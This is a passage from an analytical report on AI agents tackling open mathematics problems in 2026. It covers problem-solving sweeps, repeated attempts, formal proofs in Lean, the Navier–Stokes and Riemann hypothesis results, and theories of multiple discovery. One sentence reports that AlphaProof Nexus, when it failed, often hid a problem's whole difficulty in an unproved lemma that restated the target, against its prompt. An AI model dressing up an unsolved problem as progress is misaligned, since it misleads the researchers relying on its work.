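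In May 2026, another DeepMind team avoided wrong proofs by using the proof checker Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then. It proved or disproved nine, for a few hundred dollars each, excluding spending on the other 344. The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

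The most recent large sweep is by far the biggest, and it was not limited to Erdős problems. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to the model and described 63 percent of the results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

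| Sweep | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 | 5 new, at least in part | 0.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, conjectures about number sequences, May 2026 | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% |

Tao's March figure of 1 or 2 percent fits the sweeps of that time. Aletheia's rate was 1.9 percent, counting rediscovered solutions. The figure is now too low for the best models, but any such rate depends heavily on who chose the problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that, for the number-sequence conjectures, the DeepMind team asked Gemini to pick problems that were not famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof.

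Published papers report a much smaller share of problems left open than the sweeps do. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 mentions of named open problems, of which only 103, or 14 percent, were still open. In the sweeps, more than 90 percent stayed open, because the people running them counted every problem they tried.

### Did second attempts help?

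According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of its 372 results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues add that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, so OpenAI can't have used thousands of agents on each. The release is strong evidence for breadth across problems, but it gives little evidence about whether many attempts at each of the other 3,600 or so problems would have solved them.

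FrontierMath Erdős comes closer to answering that. Bloom picked the 68 open conjectures he considered the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with bigger budgets, and the total rose to five.

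| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Of the 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7 percent. If every attempt had had that chance, they would have resolved about 13 different conjectures instead of five. The numbers are small and the budgets varied, but the successes are far too concentrated to be luck. For most of the conjectures, each attempt's chance of success was probably close to zero at these budgets, too low for a small number of repeats to help.

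Repeats helped with the problems in between. Someone who had given up on 548 or 571 after one failure would probably have missed a solution. But the five resolutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each for the two in the first round. A laboratory that only wanted more solved problems would have done better to try a new list.

Some of the repeated successes also seem to share an argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

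AlphaProof Nexus provides a test of whether parallel runs need to share what they learn. In the full version, agents shared a pool of unfinished proofs and could call AlphaProof, a separate program that proves small steps. In the basic version, agents had no access to each other's work. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran 100 basic agents on each of the nine statements that the full version had resolved, and at least one agent succeeded on every statement.

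This is one of the better results for independent attempts, with two reservations. First, the full version had already resolved all nine statements, and nobody reports running the basic agents on the other 344. Second, each basic agent also did a good deal of sequential work, since it revised its proof whenever Lean reported an error and left notes for its next session. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on most of the other seven. Smaller models running in the same basic way solved none of the nine.

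### Objects that a program can score

The card game Set has 81 cards, each with four features that can take three values. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A collection of cards that contains no set can have at most 20 cards. Mathematicians call such a collection a *cap set* and study how large it can be when the cards have more features.

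A good cap set is hard to find but easy to score. A program checks that no three members form a set, then counts the members. The score also shows progress, because a collection of 500 is better than one of 490, whereas half a proof has no obvious score.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this approach in 2023. It kept a pool of short programs that build cap sets, showed a language model some of the best ones, asked for a better one, and ran and scored each new program. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of size 512, where the previous record was 496. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts this among the first results a language model achieved on an open problem. FunSearch also found better rules for bin packing, the task of fitting objects into as few containers as possible.

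AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, works the same way on programs that can be hundreds of lines long. According to DeepMind's own comparison, FunSearch used millions of samples from the language model and AlphaEvolve used thousands, which suggests that a better model can replace many attempts.

In both systems, each new program starts from earlier programs with high scores, much as each generation of Dawkins's program started from the string closest to its target. Both systems are therefore hybrid searches, and their results can't show what the same number of independent attempts would have found.

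Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes the broadest test of AlphaEvolve. In the first half of 2025, Tao and three other mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team needed only a day or two for each, though they were not experts in many of the fields.

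A later result depended on people noticing something that the score didn't measure. In October 2025, five mathematicians were searching for pairs of permutations (orderings of a list) that scored high on a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines if the length of the list was a power of two. The group then worked out what the code was doing and found enormous hypercubes (cubes in many dimensions) that nobody had looked for. They published this in January 2026.

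Few open problems can be set up this way. Most require a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, and a search for an object can never prove that the object doesn't exist. Of OpenAI's 372 results, only 78 were counterexamples. Scoring programs can also be unreliable. In July 2026, the organisers of another benchmark of open problems removed two problems because the checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

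Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to extend the method to proofs, which Lean only accepts or rejects. They had a cheaper model compare how plausible, clear and novel unfinished proofs looked, then turned its judgements into Elo ratings that guided the full version of AlphaProof Nexus. The full version's savings on two statements suggest that even a rough score can help, although AlphaProof may account for part of the savings.

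### Large jobs with a known route

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on the original proof.

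A month later, Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages and took many mathematicians several decades. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, formalised it in 24 days. If there were 50 agents, each would have covered about a dozen pages a day.

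These jobs divide well because Lean lets people use a lemma (an intermediate result) before anyone has proved it. Someone states the lemma and writes *sorry* in place of the proof. An agent can therefore prove step 600 before anyone has proved step 599, as long as it has the statement of step 599. The 600 steps still depend on one another logically, but 600 agents could work on them at once, and the job would take about as long as its slowest step. Checking a time-lock puzzle can be divided in the same way if someone has already written down all the remainders.

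A person trying to discover a proof doesn't have the list of steps. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, finding the statements of the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. AlphaProof Nexus had to find lemmas itself, and when it failed, it had frequently put the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. Adding agents would not have helped, because that lemma was as hard as the original problem.

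The 11 and 24 days are therefore good evidence of how long large jobs take, but they are poor evidence that parallel work can replace years of discovery. They are not evidence for independent attempts, since the agents were building parts of one proof. Axiom's agents also found errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but a serious one would have required somebody to find a new way around it.

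### Similar cases outside mathematics

Drug researchers were running broad searches before language models. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules, used it to rank about 6,000 known compounds by how likely they were to stop bacteria growing, and tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory. Fifty-one of them inhibited growth, and one, named halicin, also cured infections in mice. Most of the breadth came from ranking compounds by computer, which left far fewer to test in the laboratory, where each test takes time and materials.

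Engineering has more problems where candidate solutions are easy to score. Google has said that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers about 0.7 percent of the computing capacity of its data centres worldwide. Google could score each candidate rule on simulated workloads before using it on real machines.

In physics, Tsoukalas and colleagues worked with Mario Krenn to study which entangled states of several particles a simple optical device can produce. Their agent resolved several conjectures, including cases with four, six and ten particles. Krenn's group had already turned this laboratory question into one about coloured graphs, so Lean could check the answers. Most questions about nature are harder to turn into mathematics, which is probably why there are fewer such examples in other fields.

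Translating a large program into another programming language is closer to the formalisations. The old program already specifies what each part must do, so many agents can work on different parts, but they still have to agree on how the parts fit together.

### Is breadth only clearing up the easier problems?

The people who ran the early sweeps made this objection themselves. Feng and colleagues thought that none of their five new solutions amounted to a research paper and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises. They thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the five, and that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Tao told Patel much the same about the 50 or so Erdős problems that AI had helped solve by March, almost all of which had basically no literature.

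OpenAI's October results are harder to dismiss as minor problems left over by mathematicians. They cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, and Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as Fields Medal-level work.

Defenders of breadth reply that the total is what matters. Experts have little time, and a problem that the right expert could solve in a week may wait fifty years for that expert's attention. Small results can also lead further. Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 grew into a research paper, and other researchers have extended a result that AlphaProof Nexus proved in optimisation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do all sorts of new things with them. He also rejects a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that condemned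 the release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

The reply is convincing about mathematics as a whole. A few hundred solved problems are worth having even if a model failed on ten times as many. But someone who needs one particular problem solved gains nothing from solutions to others. For them, the best evidence is FrontierMath Erdős, because Bloom fixed its list of 68 conjectures before the models tried them. Repeated attempts achieved nothing on 56 of them.

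The set of problems within reach has grown quickly, though, mostly because the models improved. In March, Tao knew of three attempts to run the best models on every open Erdős problem at once, and none had produced a new solution by AI alone. By September, GPT-6 Astra could disprove problem 1, which Erdős had posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. With the same $300 budget per problem, Astra resolved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures and the older GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none.

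## How were the hardest problems solved with AI in 2026?

Four of the hardest results of 2026 came with some account of how the work was organised. The results concern distances between points in the plane, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. The people and companies behind them provided the accounts, which range from a detailed log of every agent to a few pages about ideas.

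### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid until a distance of 5 becomes 1 gives each point 12 neighbours at unit distance, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². That makes about 6n pairs. Distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids, with the number of pairs growing at most like n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks to zero as n grows.

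In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grids come from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems with more symmetries, and used a theory of infinite towers of such systems to show that the ones it needed exist. Number theorists knew the theory well but were surprised to see it used on a question about distances.

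OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, without any software for searching through proof strategies. It doesn't say how many times the model tried this problem or how long the successful attempt took. Nothing in the account suggests that agents shared results, which makes this the closest of the four results to parallel sampling. But the whole proof still had to be coherent, so the attempt that produced it involved a good deal of sequential work.

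Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In that paper, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry.

### A thousand short-lived agents, then sixty

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single vertical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the nontrivial zeros are on this line. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent.

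Claude had been trying to settle the hypothesis itself. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told it to "take a real stab" at the problem. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are separate copies of the model that each had one assignment. Together, the two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

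Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, describes both sessions. In the first, roughly 1,000 short-lived agents proposed ideas and tried to refute them, leaving a list of 106 that survived. Claude later sorted all of them into known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, numerical checks and near-tautologies. According to the paper, nothing in the final argument came from that session.

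The second session did better with fewer, longer attempts, but the length of the attempts may not explain its success. It also started with the list of failures and used it to avoid repeating them. Some entries on the list resembled an idea that Claude used later, though it's unclear from the logs whether they prompted it. Neither session proved the hypothesis, but the second answered an easier question that came up along the way.

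In the second session, one copy of Claude acted as coordinator. Each subagent saw only a written brief and the files named in it. Every result went back to the coordinator, which then decided what to launch next. Afterwards, Claude sorted the 60 launches by the purpose each had ended up serving.

| Purpose | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts at the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
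| Work that helped the paper but not the proof | 6 |
| Other results | 7 |
| Checking | 13 |
| Writing the paper and reading the literature | 2 |

The two subagents with the core ideas could not have worked at the same time, because one needed the other's result. Both also depended on a failed attempt by a subagent called R4 to construct an object that would have settled the hypothesis. R4 found that the obstacle was an operator with dozens to hundreds of negative eigenvalues. The coordinator did nothing with this finding for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for more ideas. It then suggested that counting negative directions of this kind might limit the number of zeros off the line, and gave the job to a subagent called E2.

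E2 found that the count was always zero in the cases it could compute, so the plan was useless. It then counted positive directions instead, which nobody had suggested. Suppose a stretch of the zeta function has N zeros, of which D are distinct zeros on the line. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are at most (N − D)/2 pairs. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive direction, and each pair off the line contributes one positive and one negative. The number of positive directions, P, is therefore at most D + (N − D)/2, which rearranges to

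D ≥ 2P − N

A lower bound on P can also be calculated from the primes, without knowing where any zeros are. If the eigenvalues of a matrix have a positive sum S and a sum of squares Q, at least S²/Q of them must be positive. For long stretches, this gave P ≥ 3N/4 and therefore D ≥ N/2, so at least half the zeros are on the line.

Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator briefed several subagents, and the one that succeeded, E2-pairs, again ignored part of its brief. It found an inequality that treats the zeros on and off the line separately. This gives a share of

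2 − 1/λ − λ/3

where λ sets how fine a detail the test functions can pick out. At λ = 1 the share is two thirds. Another subagent had optimised the shape of the test functions, which raised the share to 2 − 1.3275, or about 67.2 percent.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reports that E2 worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes without internet access. E2-pairs took a little over three hours to find its inequality and, after a crash, another eleven minutes to apply it. The two central steps therefore took about seven of the 38 hours between Sumner's first message of the session and the final draft. The rest went to failed approaches, checking and writing. If the coordinator had seen immediately how R4's failure could be used, it could have finished about half a day sooner, but it had no way to tell this failure from the others.

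The inequality had a five-line proof. When the coordinator gave only the statement to a subagent that had not seen the proof, the subagent proved it in under two minutes. Almost any attempt would probably have succeeded once the statement was known, so the hard part was finding it, as Litt says of the lemmas in his own work.

Some of the checking was also sequential. One referee found a gap in E2's argument and proposed the repair that the paper uses, and another subagent made the repair rigorous. The models were less good at judging the result. One referee was almost certain that the inequality was right but gave the whole two-thirds claim, which a Lean proof later confirmed, only about a 40 percent chance of being right.

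The method rests on decades of human work. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery found strong results about the zeros by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed how to use his techniques without that assumption. Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. The referees found that the four mathematicians had already published a smoothed form of E2's estimate from the primes as a theorem. So most of the argument for the 67.2 percent result already existed, and Claude added a few steps at the end that experts had missed.

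### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute included them among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, asking whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can later reach infinite speed. The simpler Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). According to Quanta Magazine, researchers often work on both sets of equations in parallel, although even a tiny amount of friction profoundly changes a fluid's behaviour.

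OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its solution. On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had a new internal model, still in training, that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and communicate with others in their group.

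The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so no group had to guess which outcome was true.

OpenAI had included the Euler equations as an easier problem. Nearly 100 agents worked on them together for about 50 hours and proved that a fluid without viscosity can reach infinite speed even when no outside force acts on it. Its staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising Millennium problem. They moved agents to it from the other problems, put the Euler solution in the prompts, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

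The groups tried different approaches at first. Later, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that solved the problem had received these insights and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

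OpenAI counts the 88 hours from when the first agents started, and says many others joined the problem later. If the agents that solved the Euler equations were among the first to start, only about 38 hours remained when they finished. Some press reports, such as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, give the impression that all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours.

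The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. That is about 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, more than the ten million tokens used by the single long run in this report's opening example. This average is rough because other groups may have used some of the tokens. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. The work was therefore a hybrid search, in which agents ran in parallel but communicated with each other, and even the average agent did a lot of work.

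Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the cost was in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 100 years of agent time, so the true total was somewhat less. OpenAI fit decades of agent time into less than four days, which meets the calendar-time standard if a single agent would have needed about as long, but nobody knows whether it would. A single agent would not have duplicated other agents' work, but it might have got stuck on a bad approach with no other agent to suggest a different one.

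No chain of dependent steps in the run can have lasted longer than 88 hours, so 88 hours of sequential work was enough for this model, given what people had published and what the model had learned by then. Before September, many mathematicians would have guessed that the problem needed much longer.

### The work that came before

The 88 hours came after several years of human research on the same approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method that relies on the term in the equations for an outside force, such as a steady push on the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts leave this term out because they assume it doesn't affect whether the flow breaks down. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force alone might be enough to make the flow break down. But their force was rough, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one.

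Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, using Claude and other models. Progress was slow for most of that time. On August 15 they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and a week later they had checked the proof in Lean. Their result was one of those behind the rumours that reached OpenAI.

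Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing of their progress. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and told reporters that the company's agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. However, Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it can't entirely rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

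However the agents came to the method, they did not have to invent the idea of using a force, because versions C and D of the problem allow one and OpenAI had assigned those versions to particular groups. The agents could also read the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for a year, while OpenAI's agents spent 50 hours on the Euler equations. We can't tell how much of the difference in speed came from OpenAI's use of far more agents, because the pair also mostly used older models and proved a different version of the result. In November, the pair released a solution of Navier–Stokes in which no outside force acts on the fluid, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's.

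### The Riemann hypothesis

When Anthropic announced its bound on the zeros in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof either. Both seem to have been right about the techniques, but on November 20 Alpöge announced a proof, which made the bound obsolete.

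Alpöge published his and Claude's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis as Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In one check, described by Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, all 175,187 files passed without errors.

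Alpöge's announcement of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis includes a timeline that Claude compiled. It covers about six weeks, from a result by OpenAI on October 6 to the completed proof on November 16 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis one day, and had spent years learning any tools he thought might help.

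OpenAI published its result in the release from its sweep of about 4,000 open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Such zeros would be extreme exceptions to a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. Alpöge recognised the method as a simplified form of an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different number system.

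Stepanov's argument uses a nonzero polynomial that equals zero at every point in a set to limit how many points the set can contain. If the polynomial has degree d, it has at most d zeros, so the set has at most d points. If each point is a zero of multiplicity m, it counts as m of those zeros, so the set has at most d/m points.

OpenAI's version had no multiplicity. Multiplicity is hard to reproduce with whole numbers because finding a repeated zero means taking derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had an idea that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. They tried a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for some of the missing multiplicity. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum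 over the primes up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge describes these ideas but doesn't say how many agents Claude used, how many tokens they wrote, or how many approaches failed. The proof is therefore good evidence that a mathematician and a model could do in six weeks what Tao had recently speculated might take until 2050, but almost no evidence about how many attempts that took.

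Alpöge's proof shows how a broad search and sustained work can be combined across companies. Its starting point came from a wide sweep by OpenAI, which was not looking for a step towards the proof. Most results in that sweep came from a single agent working for about three hours. Somebody then had to notice which of the several hundred results could lead further and work on it for weeks. Alpöge could do this because he had studied the subject for years.

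The proof's length is a poor measure of its depth. On November 25, a shortened version appeared with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Mathematicians also simplified OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, mostly with AI, until Kevin Barreto, one of the two hobbyists who had been giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, got it down to three pages. A short proof is easier to find by luck than a long one, but nobody had found this one before OpenAI's model did.

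Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to a proof without AI. He had been working on a draft of more than 900 pages and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can fix it, this will be a rare case of the same theorem being proved independently through one person's sustained work and through a much faster effort with AI.

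### What the four accounts can't settle

The table puts the organisation of the four efforts side by side.

| | Unit distances | Zeta zeros | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Not disclosed | About 60, after about 1,000 in an earlier session | About 10,000, after nearly 100 on the Euler equations | Not disclosed |
| Time | Not disclosed | 38 hours for the second session, up to the final draft | 88 hours | About six weeks |
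| Output tokens | Not disclosed | 31 million in both sessions | About 130 billion | Not disclosed |
| Sharing between agents | None reported | Through a coordinator | Within groups, and later between them | Not disclosed |
| Human steering | Choice of problems | Short messages from a non-mathematician | Staff moved agents and passed on results | A mathematician chose the approach |
| Earlier work | Erdős's grids and known number theory | Montgomery's methods and later extensions | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's use of a force | Stepanov's argument and OpenAI's October result |

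Navier–Stokes took about 4,000 times as many tokens as the bound on the zeta zeros. This may be because it was a harder problem, or because OpenAI was in a hurry and had the machines. OpenAI did not try to find out how few agents would have been enough.

Companies also rarely announce that an AI system has failed to solve a famous problem. At least three AI efforts on the Riemann hypothesis had failed before Alpöge's succeeded. Two were Sumner's sessions with Claude, and the third was part of OpenAI's effort in September, which began with every open Millennium problem. We know about Sumner's sessions because the second one produced the new bound, and about OpenAI's attempt because the same effort solved Navier–Stokes. There may have been many other attempts that produced nothing.

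OpenAI's effort gives a partial idea of the failure rate. OpenAI started with six Millennium problems and solved one, Navier–Stokes. But it moved agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so those problems never got as much computing. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to everything other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI has not said how those 170 billion were divided.

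None of these runs is known to have been repeated without communication, which would test whether parallel sampling could have done the same. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing, but it did so because a model had already succeeded, and there is no sign that communication played a part in that success. For Navier–Stokes, communication is only one possible reason for the success. The agents also got a better model partway through, had the Euler solution in their prompts, and were directed by staff who decided where to send them.

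Tsoukalas and colleagues' isolated agents passed a smaller test of this kind on nine Erdős statements. The Euler equations would be a much harder test, but a large laboratory could afford it. A hundred isolated agents using 13 million tokens each, as on Navier–Stokes, would use 1.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $65,000 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. They would have to use the same internal model as the original agents, without access to anything published since.

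## Can more researchers replace years of research?

Scientists have often worked on the same problem without knowing of one another, much as isolated agents would. Sociologists call a discovery a *multiple* when two or more scientists make it independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this idea itself since Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his stronger claim that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring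 distinctive explanation". Merton still thought genius mattered, because although other people would eventually make all of a great scientist's discoveries, it would take a considerable number of them to do it.

Multiples, in which several scientists independently make the same discovery, suggest that one scientist can stand in for another, but not that a hundred scientists can do twenty years of work in a few months. The scientists behind these discoveries had worked on their problems at length. Darwin had worked on his theory for about twenty years when he published it.

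Whether more researchers can replace years of research depends on why a discovery takes twenty years. If success is a matter of luck, with the same small chance every year, a hundred people working separately would have their first success after about ten weeks on average. If everyone needs about twenty years to work through the necessary steps, with a standard deviation of two years, the fastest of the hundred would still need about fifteen. Discoveries made at nearly the same time are weaker evidence for the second case than they seem, because publication produces some of that pattern. Anyone who would have succeeded ten years later reads the answer instead.

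Merton also pointed out that we usually know only about the scientists who succeeded, not how many others tried and failed, so nobody could say how many researchers a problem needs for a good chance of a solution by a given date. He used this to defend duplicated effort. A funder who supports only one team per problem to avoid waste may end up with no solution.

### Apples and pickers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand ripe apples at random. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so the share of apples that nobody touches is e^(−μ), or 37 percent when μ = 1. Another 37 percent have one hand, and the remaining 26 percent are multiples, with two or more.

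The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that this model predicts the frequencies in Merton's list of multiples very well. Merton's evidence then supports a different conclusion from his own. If chance decides who finds what, many possible discoveries go unmade, just as many apples stay on the tree. In a later study of 579 multiples, Simonton found that chance explained the pattern better than genius or the spirit of the times.

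Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute the Poisson model but agree with Merton about inevitability. They looked for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, using a score based on later citations:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

Here N_i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. A high score means that people stopped citing the older work. Among 12,564 papers with high scores and at least 100 citations, a few earlier papers had far more successors than a Poisson distribution would predict. Merton's 264 cases and Simonton's list of 1,434 had the same long tail.

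If Li and colleagues are right, researchers crowd around some potential discoveries and neglect others, so adding people produces even more duplicates than Price's model predicts. Their measure is loose, though. They count the double helix as a multiple discovery because Watson and Crick and Franklin and Gosling both described it in 1953, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data, so the two groups' work wasn't fully independent.

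Simonton's other well-known finding is about quantity and quality. When he divided the careers of ten classical composers into five-year periods, the periods with more compositions also tended to have more successful ones. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write his model for scientists as

H = ρT + u

where T is the number of papers a scientist produces, H is the number of hits, ρ is the average hit rate, and u covers differences between individuals. If this is right, writing more papers neither raises nor lowers a scientist's chance of a hit with each one. This resembles a constant hazard rate, where ten people who write one paper each can expect as many hits as one person who writes ten.

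Forthmann and Dumas found that the model fitted data on 50 eminent neurosurgeons fairly well. Surgeons who wrote more papers tended to have more citations (a correlation of 0.61). But six surgeons had clearly higher hit rates than nearly all the rest, while Charles Elsberg, one of the most prolific, had one of the lowest. People with Elsberg's hit rate would have to write many more papers to produce as many hits as one of the six. The model also counts every hit equally, so we can't use it to judge whether ten ordinary hits could replace a single result that took ten years.

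### Zhang alone, Polymath together

Work on the gaps between prime numbers gives a closer comparison, because one person and then, within months, a crowd worked on the same problem. In May 2013, Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved any finite limit before. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two.

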